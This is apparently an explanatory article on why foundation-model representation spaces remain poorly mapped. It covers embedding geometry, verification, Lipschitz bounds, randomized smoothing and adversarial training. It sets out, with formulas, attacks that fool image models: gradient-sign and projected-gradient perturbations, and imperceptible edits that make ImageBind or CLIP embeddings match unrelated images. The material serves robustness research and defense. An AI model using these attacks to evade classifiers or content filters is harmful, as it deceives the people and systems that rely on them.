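# Why the representation spaces of foundation models are still poorly mapped although their adversarial inputs are well known

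## What a representation space is and what a full description of it would contain

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many applications then reuse. For example, a photo search tool and a content filter can both run on the same model. Applications usually use the output of the model's encoder, a function that turns an input such as an image or a sentence into a long list of numbers. This list is the input's representation, and the application works from it alone. A list of n numbers is also a point in an n-dimensional space, so every image or sentence has a location there. The model's representation space is this space together with how inputs are arranged in it.

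*Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) mainly studies ImageBind, a model from Meta that places images, text and sound in one shared space. ImageBind's image encoder accepts pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so an input contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The output contains 1,024. The encoder is thus a function f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ, with m = 150,528 and n = 1,024. Any continuous function from ℝᵐ to a space with fewer dimensions sends some different inputs to the same point, so some inputs must share a representation, but it is hard to find out which ones.

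An encoder computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer into new ones, each produced by a unit (or neuron). Every layer therefore has its own representation, and researchers choose which to study. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), a study of image classifiers, uses the second-to-last layer, just before the network picks a class. Salman and colleagues used the encoder's final output, usually called the "embedding". Results for one layer may not hold for another.

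Researchers mostly use two measures of how close a pair of representations is. One is ordinary straight-line distance, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖: subtract the lists number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The other is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one draws them as arrows from the origin:

f(x) · f(x′) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, whatever their lengths. It can disagree with distance. For example, a toy encoder that returns only two numbers per input might represent three inputs as (3, 4), (6, 8) and (4, 3). By distance, (3, 4) is much closer to (4, 3), at 1.41, than to (6, 8), at 5, but its cosine similarity is slightly higher with (6, 8), at 1, than with (4, 3), at 0.96.

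An application is a second function g that runs on the output of the encoder f, so its answer for an input x is g(f(x)). If f(x) = f(x′), then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)), whatever g is and however well its developers trained it. If an encoder gives a lizard and a church the same 1,024 numbers, every application built on those numbers will give the same answer for both. Nearly equal representations constrain the answer less. A linear classifier computes a score w · f(x) + b, and if two representations are a distance d apart, their scores differ by at most ‖w‖ × d. If ‖w‖ = 2 and d = 0.01, the scores differ by at most 0.02, which is too little to change the answer except in borderline cases. An application whose output changes more steeply with the representation could still distinguish the two inputs.

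### The two findings of 2013

Most of the current questions go back to two results that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). One was the discovery of adversarial inputs in deep networks. For a given image, they searched for the smallest change that would make a trained network misclassify it. They found one for every sample they tried, and the changes were almost invisible.

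The other result came from a method researchers often used at the time to interpret a unit, which was to collect the images that activated it most and look for a common theme, such as white flowers. Szegedy and colleagues did this for single units in the high layers and then for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the units. The images that scored highest along a random direction had themes just as recognizable. Apparently the individual units, which are the coordinates of the space, were not special, and any meaning the layer held was a property of the space as a whole.

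The evidence for this was weaker than for the adversarial inputs, because it relied on people looking at small sets of pictures. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objected, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), that people are very good at finding themes in random collections. In one psychology experiment he cites, participants found a random list of words to be "related to motel service". His objection undermines both the older claim that single units have meanings and the claim that random directions are equally meaningful.

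In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that a layer's units detect, instead of judging the units by eye. They trained AlexNet, an early image network, to recognize places, then checked each of the 256 units in one layer against a large set of images with labels for objects, parts, materials and colors. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the image areas where it was most active overlapped sufficiently with the areas that carried the label. Next they rotated the layer's axes at random. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, and the rest of the network can undo it exactly, so the rotated layer is just as useful for classification. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If random directions were as meaningful as units, the number should have stayed about the same.

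In language models the effect is much smaller. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched each unit of one model with the most similar unit of another and measured how well the pairs agreed on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was tiny but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation optimized for agreement produced a much higher correlation than either. So the 2013 claim was too strong, at least in the networks where anyone has tested it this way, but the units are far from being the natural axes of the space. It took 13 years to learn this much about whether the coordinates of a representation space mean anything, which is arguably the most basic question about it.

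Adversarial inputs received much more attention. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a public list of papers on them, which had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda University continues the list with an automatic classifier, which had picked out another 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026. When the machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) made the 2013 paper runner-up for its Test of Time award, the award citation credited the paper with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defenses but did not mention its finding about units.

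Salman and colleagues wrote that small adversarial inputs are well known, while "the structures of the representation space are not well characterized". Their partial answer was to alter images imperceptibly until their representations matched those of quite different images. They also argued more broadly that a good benchmark score doesn't show how a model behaves across the whole space of possible inputs, because even the largest dataset covers that space very sparsely.

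### One example against all inputs

Research on adversarial inputs moved faster than research on representation spaces partly because one example is enough to prove that an adversarial input exists. Suppose someone claims that a small change δ moves the representation of an image x a long way. Anyone can check this by running the encoder f on x and on x + δ and measuring the distance between the outputs. If the distance is large, the claim is true of that model, however δ was found. In symbols, the claim is that *there exists* a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ > τ, where ε is the perturbation budget (the largest change allowed) and τ is the threshold for a long way.

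A description of the space consists of "for all" claims, such as "for all changes within the budget, the representation stays within τ" or "for all inputs with a given representation, some property holds." Checking individual cases can't establish such claims because there are far too many cases. If each of ImageBind's 150,528 input numbers can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Even the number of images that differ from a given photograph by at most one brightness step in each value has more than 71,000 digits. By comparison, ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, contains 1.2 million images.

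Most of those possible images are meaningless static, and the 2013 results showed that a random sample can be a poor guide to how a network responds to the rest. Two of the figures Shalizi picked out from the paper are for handwritten digits, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with an average size of 0.1 left a network's accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with an average size of only 0.063 reduced it to zero. The damage depends on the direction of the change, and in a space with this many dimensions a random sample is very unlikely to include the worst direction.

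Some statements about all inputs can be proved without checking the inputs one by one. A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. If L is 2, a change of size 0.1 can move the representation by at most 0.2. But if the smallest L that anyone can prove is a million, the same change might move the representation by 100,000 or hardly at all. Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds and pointed out that small ones rule out adversarial inputs, but large ones don't show that any exist. Shalizi was not persuaded that large constants explained the phenomenon, since Szegedy and colleagues could only bound them from above. He also noted that a Lipschitz constant describes the whole function, while an adversarial input is a problem at a particular place.

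A single example can refute a general claim about a representation space, such as the claim that images with similar representations always have similar content. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* provides a counterexample by picking two images at random and adjusting the first until its representation nearly matches that of the second. The two images still have drastically different content. This counterexample leaves open what the correct description of the relationship between representation and content is.

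### The six parts of a description

In one sense a complete description already exists, because the 630 million parameters of ImageBind's image encoder determine f exactly. Anyone can run the model to find out where an image lands. We still lack a description that is much shorter than the model but gives correct answers about inputs nobody has tried. It would need six parts.

At the most local level, a full description would cover how fast the representation changes when a single input changes slightly, and in which directions. Salman and colleagues measured this for individual images, but a measurement at one image guarantees nothing about other images. A full description would also include the equivalence classes, each of which is the set of all inputs that share a representation. These sets show what information the encoder discards, and therefore which distinctions no application can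 recover.

A full description would also cover the overall shape of the space, including whether representations of real inputs fill it or lie on a thinner, curved surface inside it, and how its regions connect. Researchers have found some pieces of this shape. *Capsule Lens* (2026) lists several, including circles for the days of the week and the months, and polytopes (shapes with flat sides) for categories. The paper also remarks that this field often works from sweeping hypotheses with "suggestive yet partial evidence". That seems fair, since a circle for the days of the week covers only seven concepts and reveals little about how the thousands of others are laid out.

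A usable map also needs a list of features, the properties of the input that the model represents. A common assumption is that each feature is a direction in the space. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this a useful approximation in some settings but does not treat it as a universal law. Researchers also disagree about where to look for features. Many train a second network to extract them, whereas Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its legible parts.

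The fifth part is an account of what different models share, because a description that had to be redone from scratch for each new model would be of limited use. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that vision networks with very different designs share some underlying dimensions. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared how accurately physical measurements can be read from the representations of eight vision models, and found that models with similar accuracy were no more likely to have similar representations. Both results can be true, since two spaces may share some dimensions and differ in the rest.

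The last part is correct predictions about inputs not used to produce the description. Without them, the other five parts could simply be a summary of the data at hand. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats prediction as the strongest test of any claim about a model's internals, and also asks that such claims be falsifiable and reproducible. It rates four common families of methods against these three standards and finds none that meets them all. Some researchers have begun to try the predictive test directly. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) examines whether the angles between concepts inside a small model predict which combinations the same model will fail on.

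No result so far provides all six parts for any foundation model, and two of the teams best placed to attempt something like it have turned to other work. Google DeepMind's interpretability group announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks and toward problems with a more direct practical payoff. Anthropic's team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, it now concentrates on research that can help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, such as the need to investigate misbehavior in current models, so the change does not show that a full description is out of reach.

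## Finding small adversarial changes and ruling them out

Anyone who searches for an adversarial input must first decide which changes count as small. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) specifies a set S of changes that the attacker may make, which researchers now usually call a threat model. S normally contains every change δ whose size is at most the perturbation budget ε.

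The size of a change δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The max norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single input number. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the straight-line length of the whole change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one step in an 8-bit image is 1/255. A max-norm limit of 4/255 therefore allows each of ImageBind's 150,528 input numbers to change by up to four steps, which gives a Euclidean length of up to 4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 6.1.

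A Euclidean budget of 1 is much tighter for changes of that kind, allowing only about 0.66 steps per input number if the attacker spreads the change evenly. But it also allows concentrated changes, such as changing one pixel by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). A budget therefore means little unless you know the norm. Neither norm matches human perception very well. For example, sliding a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but it is a large change under both.

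### Following the gradient

The 2013 search for adversarial inputs solved a slow optimization problem for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. It starts by running the model on an image x and computing the loss J, a number that is higher the more wrong the output is. Then it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list with one entry per input number, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that input number rises. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input number by the full budget in that direction:

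x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, so the whole attack takes little more computation than running the model a few times. Changing each input number by about one brightness step was enough to alter the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. On handwritten digits, with a much larger limit of 0.25 on the change to each input number, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read these digits easily. The same procedure works on an encoder without a classifier if one replaces the loss with the distance the representation moves.

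A linear score shows why the gradient is so much better than guessing. Suppose a score is w · x, with 150,528 weights that are each either +0.01 or −0.01, and every input number changes by 1/255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all the products are positive and the score rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the signs are random, the products mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only

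√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

Both changes are the same size by either norm, yet one has 388 times the effect of the other. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the resolution of the image. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random signs, the chance that a random change produces even a tenth of the aligned shift is below 1 in 10³²⁶. But the gradient of the score is w, so computing it once gives all 150,528 signs.

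Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same difference in training. When they trained their digit network on images with ε randomly added or subtracted at each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits. Training it on gradient-sign digits instead lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

Real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that the gradient-sign direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. The linear example therefore explains why a gradient finds adversarial changes that sampling misses, but it does not fully explain why networks are vulnerable.

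Because the gradient changes along the way, one big step can overshoot or head in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. Under the max norm, the projection clips each input number so that it differs from its original value by no more than the budget. Suppose a number starts at brightness 100, the budget is 4 levels and α is 1 level. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the number goes to 101, 102, 103 and 104. A fifth step would make it 105, so the projection returns it to 104. If the gradient's sign flips midway, the number moves back down. Attackers usually repeat the run from several random starting points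 within the budget and keep the most damaging result.

To check whether the attack misses anything, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small test images. The runs ended at points far apart but with almost the same loss. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

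A failed attack may only mean that the search was too weak. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a defended ResNet-101 classifier on 1,000 photographs under two attacks with the same budget. The classifier got 46.5% right under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, but only 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. The first attack therefore missed an adversarial change for at least 43 of the photographs.

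### Exact verification

For some networks, an exact method can prove that no harmful change exists within the budget. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and standard algorithms can determine whether any allowed change alters the answer.

If the budget leaves k units undecided, there are up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 units. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives this as one reason why the direct approach doesn't scale to large networks. *Reluplex* (2017), an early verifier, puts off splitting into cases for as long as it can. This let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, including those in a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, though its running time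 is still exponential in the worst case.

Current tools use an approach called branch and bound, which computes rough bounds first and splits the problem into cases only where those bounds are inconclusive. Consider a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1, whose score is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x). We want to prove that the score never falls below −0.5. If we bound the two terms separately, the first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, which only shows that the score is at least −1. This bound is too loose, so we split on whether the second unit is on. When x ≤ 0, the second term is 0 and the score is at least 0. When x > 0, both units are on and the score is (x + 1) − x = 1. The score therefore never falls below −0.5. In a large network, each split can leave cases that need further splits, which increases the running time.

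*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner was α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool that computes its bounds on graphics processors and supports many network designs, including transformers. The organizers call neural network verification "an open problem" despite years of work. They cap the total time for each set of related problems at six hours, which allows an average of 3.6 minutes per problem for a set of 100.

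The scoring rules reflect the difference between finding a harmful change and ruling one out. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organizers generally don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, which the organizers check by running the network. There is no equally simple check for a proof. Checking inputs has also caused trouble, because computers round numbers while many proofs assume exact arithmetic. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer apply that tolerance to the input.

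A successful verification is exact, but it covers only one property of one network, around one input and within one budget. The property is often that the predicted class stays the same, so the representation may move in any way that does not change the class. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express properties that involve several runs of the same network, such as a limit on the distance between the representations of two inputs that both vary. The new format was designed to remove that restriction.

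### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much a function's output can change relative to the change in its input, provides a guarantee with less computation. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of its score. If the score for x is 0.5 and L is 2, no change shorter than 0.5/2 = 0.25 can bring the score to zero, so the answer stays the same within that radius. Finding a small L is difficult. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* that the usual method is to find a constant for each layer and multiply them. The product is always valid, but often far too large.

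A linear layer's Lipschitz constant under the Euclidean norm is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 10, so multiplying the constants gives a bound of 100. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row would have a bound of 10²⁰, while the true constant would still be 1. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple kinds of networks, so no efficient general method is known.

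Transformers, which include ImageBind and most other foundation models, pose a further obstacle. A transformer divides its input into pieces called tokens, such as patches of an image or fragments of words. Its self-attention layers then replace each token's numbers with a weighted average over all the tokens, where the weights depend on products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

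The simplest case of their proof uses tokens that are single numbers. When the layer updates token xᵢ, it gives token xⱼ a weight proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a learned constant. If xᵢ = 0, all the weights are equal and the output is the plain average. If xᵢ then moves slightly away from 0, the weights tilt toward some tokens, and the output changes at a rate of

a × (variance of the tokens) + 1/N

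where N is the number of tokens. With a = 1 and the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the rate is 67. With 0, 100 and −100 it is 6,667, and it keeps growing as the tokens spread out.

Image encoders still have a finite Lipschitz constant in practice, because pixel values are bounded and, as Kim and colleagues point out, any function with continuous derivatives has a finite constant on a bounded set of inputs. But the constant may be very large. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that, for tokens of bounded size, the constant of a self-attention layer grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens, up to a factor that depends on the size limit. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bounds increase with sequence length and the size of the inputs. In a model with many such layers, these constants multiply.

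Researchers can also design a network so that the bound is small from the start. Hu and colleagues built LipNeXt mainly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and replaced attention with simple shifts of information between neighboring image positions. Every layer then has a constant of 1, and so does the whole network. They scaled this design to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of the kind had 32 million or fewer. But they had to train LipNeXt from scratch, and the method gives no bound for existing models.

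A Lipschitz bound is the only guarantee in this section that applies directly to the representation and holds for every pair of inputs. It limits how far apart the representations of two inputs can be, but it allows different inputs to have the same representation. An encoder that gave every image the same 1,024 numbers would have a Lipschitz constant of 0 and be perfectly robust, but its output would be useless because it would contain no information about the image. Local estimates can be more informative about a particular region of the space than a single global constant.

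### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the network altogether. Given any classifier f, it builds a new classifier g that adds random noise to the input many times, runs f on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each input number. Cohen and colleagues proved that if f returns the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g's answer cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

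R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, let σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9. The other classes together have a probability of at most 0.1, so we can set p_B = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The formula holds because noise smooths the classifier. If p is the probability of the top class, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, however irregular f is. With σ = 0.5, it can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. It starts at 1.28, so it can reach 0 only at a distance of 0.64 or more. At 0, p equals one half and the top class could lose its majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved if these probabilities are all we know about f.

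In practice nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them from a sample. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. The sample size also limits the radius that the method can certify, to about 1.6 at σ = 0.5 even if all 10,000 copies receive the same answer. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% risk rules the method out for security-critical uses. The amount of computation may be the more serious drawback, because reducing the risk requires more copies, and at 10,000 runs per image researchers already test only small samples of images.

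The certificate applies to the smoothed model g, and the original model f may be as vulnerable as before. It depends only on f's outputs on noisy copies of the input. The theorem holds for any function f, which is why smoothing works on very large models. For the same reason, two encoders that arrange their inputs in completely different ways could have identical certificates, so the certificates give no information about the models' representation spaces.

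### Adversarial training

The methods so far test or certify a model. Adversarial training tries to produce a model that resists attack in the first place. Mądry and colleagues express it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximization looks for the most harmful allowed change to each image, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to make the loss at that change small. In practice, training takes a batch of images, attacks them with a few steps of projected gradient descent, updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions, and repeats this with the next batch. Every attack step requires another gradient computation, so three-step attacks make training roughly four times as expensive.

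If the inner maximum were small for some image, no allowed change could fool the model on that image. But projected gradient descent only finds a lower bound on the maximum, so adversarial training can't guarantee this. Still, it has lasted better than most other defenses. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later defeated many defenses that had looked effective, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) calls adversarial training the de facto standard for training robust models from scratch.

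An encoder that many applications share has no single set of labels to defend. TeCoA fine-tunes the encoder on attacked images from one labeled dataset, in the hope that the robustness carries over to other tasks. FARE needs no labels. *FPT-Noise* (2025) describes it as fine-tuning the embeddings themselves for robustness while preserving the original features. In effect, FARE penalizes the distance between the new encoder's embedding of an attacked image and the old encoder's embedding of the clean one. This distance describes the representation space more directly than a classifier's accuracy can, but only near the training images, and only as well as the attack can search there.

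### Measured robustness in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this work, measures accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained models in its records with ordinarily trained ones. On ImageNet, the most robust model classifies 78.8% of clean images correctly and 62.1% under attack. The best ordinary model classifies 91.0% of clean images correctly, and ordinary models average about 8.5 points higher on clean images than robust models with the same architecture. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress there seems to have stalled, or at least moved elsewhere.

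The best figures for image classifiers on ImageNet come from different threat models:

| Model | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy within the budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | Max norm, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% under attack | Reznik and colleagues |
| MeanSparse Swin-L, adversarially trained | Max norm, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% under attack | Bunzel |
| BEiT-v2 with denoiser and smoothing | Euclidean, 0.5 | 79% | 74% certified | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
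| BEiT-v2 with denoiser and smoothing | Euclidean, 1.0 | 79% | 64% certified | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| LipNeXt, two billion parameters | Euclidean, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% certified | Hu and colleagues |
| LipNeXt, two billion parameters | Euclidean, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% certified | Hu and colleagues |

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it, while certified accuracy is a lower limit. The table does not show that smoothing beats adversarial training, because a certificate for a Euclidean radius of 1 covers max-norm changes of only about 0.66 brightness steps at this resolution, while the first two rows allow changes of four steps.

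The smoothing results are much better than in 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. Much of the gain comes from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which removes most of the noise from each copy before the classifier sees it. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 64% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The two LipNeXt rows describe separate models, each trained for its own budget.

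Foundation models do much worse without a defense. OpenAI's CLIP places images and captions in a shared space, and many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use its image encoder. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that plain CLIP classified 59.7% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but only 1.2% of attacked ones. Adversarial training with TeCoA raised accuracy on attacked images to 18.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 34.9%. FARE, another adversarial training method, reached 14.0% on attacked images and 48.8% on clean ones. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) treats this trade-off as a general problem of adversarial training, and notes that training such models robustly from scratch takes a lot of computing power.

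*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting* introduces a prompt-tuning method that did far better, with 58.4% accuracy under attack and 66.0% on clean images. Prompt tuning learns additional inputs for the model instead of retraining the whole encoder. The best of the other prompt-tuning methods in the comparison reached only 22.4% under attack. Many defenses have been broken by attacks designed specifically for them, so it seems safest to treat the 58.4% as an upper limit for now.

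A robust encoder can help the systems built on it. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder once and then swaps it into a vision-language model such as LLaVA. The same encoder is used to classify images, caption them and answer questions about them. This avoids a separate round of adversarial training for each task, which would take too much compute to scale.

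A robust model does not necessarily have a more sensible representation space. Reznik and colleagues tested one part of this, whether robust classifiers draw boundaries between categories where people do. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four robust classifiers confidently choose different classes, and asked 60 people to pick between the two classes. On the images designed around it, each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people matched those choices at least 85% of the time. The low average is partly a result of the design, because a person who agrees with one classifier must disagree with the other. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between one person and another. These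 models therefore share something with human vision, but resistance to small changes has not given them human-like boundaries between categories.

This is less surprising given how little of the input space a robustness test covers. Even a proof that a model is safe at 4/255 around all 1.2 million ImageNet training images would cover less than one part in 10^226,000 of the space of possible images at ImageBind's resolution. Most of the remaining space is static, but it also includes all photographs not yet taken.

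Language models also remain vulnerable to attack. Text has no brightness steps, so the norms above do not apply directly, and researchers have to define the allowed changes in other ways. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks and defenses for language models and for models that combine text with images, and lists open challenges for both.

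## Measuring the space around one input

An attack or a certificate gives one answer about the neighborhood of an input: either some allowed change does harm or none does. A description of the representation space has to include how far each small change moves the representation, even though many changes hardly move it at all. The standard tool for this is the Jacobian J, a matrix whose entries are the rates at which each output number changes with each input number. For an encoder f with m inputs and n outputs, J has n rows and m columns, and a small change δ to an input x moves the representation by about

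f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ

An encoder that maps three numbers to two might have, at some input, a Jacobian with rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0). A step of 0.01 along the first input axis then moves the output by 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The same step along the second axis moves it by 0.001, and along the third axis it doesn't move the output. All three steps use the same perturbation budget, but the first moves the output 30 times as far as the second.

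In a real encoder, the most and least sensitive directions are rarely single pixels. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, finds them by writing J as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of U are the output directions they lead to. The diagonal of Σ contains the singular values, the factors by which J stretches a step in each direction. In the example they are 3 and 0.1. If a step of 0.01 points equally along all three axes, the output moves by 0.0173, almost entirely because of the first axis.

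The third axis in the example is the null space, the set of input directions along which the representation does not change, to first order. The directions perpendicular to it form the normal space. A matrix with n rows and m columns has at most n nonzero singular values, so its null space has at least m − n dimensions. ImageBind's Jacobian is 1,024 × 150,528, so its null space has at least 149,504 dimensions, or 99.3% of the input dimensions. According to the *ImageBind* paper (2023), the encoders also normalize their embeddings to the same length. An embedding can then change direction but not length, which raises the minimum dimension of the null space by one.

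These figures come from counting rows and columns, so they would be the same for an untrained network of the same size. Training determines which directions lie in the null space and how large the singular values are for the rest.

### The pullback metric

The Jacobian also provides a way to measure distances between inputs by their effect on the model. The squared length of the output change is

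‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ

and the matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric, because it carries distances in the output back to the input. In the example it has 9, 0.01 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving the output by 0.03 takes a step of 0.01 along the first axis or 0.3 along the second, and no step along the third axis is long enough.

Using JᵀJ means measuring output changes by straight-line distance. Another output metric H gives JᵀHJ, which can rank the directions differently. Suppose an application depends heavily on the second output, so we multiply squared changes in that output by 10,000. The diagonal becomes 9, 100 and 0, and the second axis is now more sensitive than the first. The third axis stays at zero because moving along it doesn't change the output, so the distance is zero under any metric. The null space is therefore a property of the encoder, while the order of the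 remaining directions also depends on which output changes we decide matter.

### Matching one image's embedding to another's

To find inputs that share a representation, Salman and colleagues start with an image x₀ and a target image x_tg, and look for a change Δx that minimizes

L = ½ ‖f(x₀ + Δx) − f(x_tg)‖²

The gradient of this loss is approximately Jᵀ(f(x₀ + Δx) − f(x_tg)), the transposed Jacobian times the remaining gap. Each step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the pixels. The method uses no label or classifier, and the loss does not limit the size of Δx.

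In the three-input example, suppose both outputs are 0.06 below their targets. The gradient is (−0.18, −0.006, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first input rises by 0.018, which closes 90% of the gap in the first output. The second input rises by 0.0006, which closes 0.1% of the gap in the second output. Each later step closes another 0.1% of the remaining gap, so closing half of it takes about 700 steps. The third input never changes. A full match requires a change of 0.02 in the first input and 0.6 in the second. The weak direction therefore makes the procedure slow and accounts for most of the change to the input.

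Matching is similarly slow on ImageBind, where Salman and colleagues needed about 25,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and about 3,000 with a rate of 0.09. A match should exist because, to first order, the procedure solves 1,024 equations with 150,528 unknowns, and a system with so many spare unknowns almost always has solutions. It is more surprising that the necessary change to the image is too small to see.

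They altered pictures of cats so that ImageBind, used as a classifier without modification, labeled them as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. They also altered pictures of a church, some golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry to match one photograph of a boy with a fish, and ImageBind put them all in the same class. They even made an image of random static match a photograph. The procedure also worked on several versions of CLIP and on five other vision transformers, including BEiT and Swin, and on images from three datasets. The paper shows many examples, which it describes as randomly chosen, but gives no success rate.

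Sabour, Cao and colleagues had reported the basic finding several years earlier, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015). They altered images imperceptibly so that a network's internal layers responded as they do to a natural image of another class. Salman and colleagues used a much larger model and also measured the space around the image.

### Sensitivity in different directions

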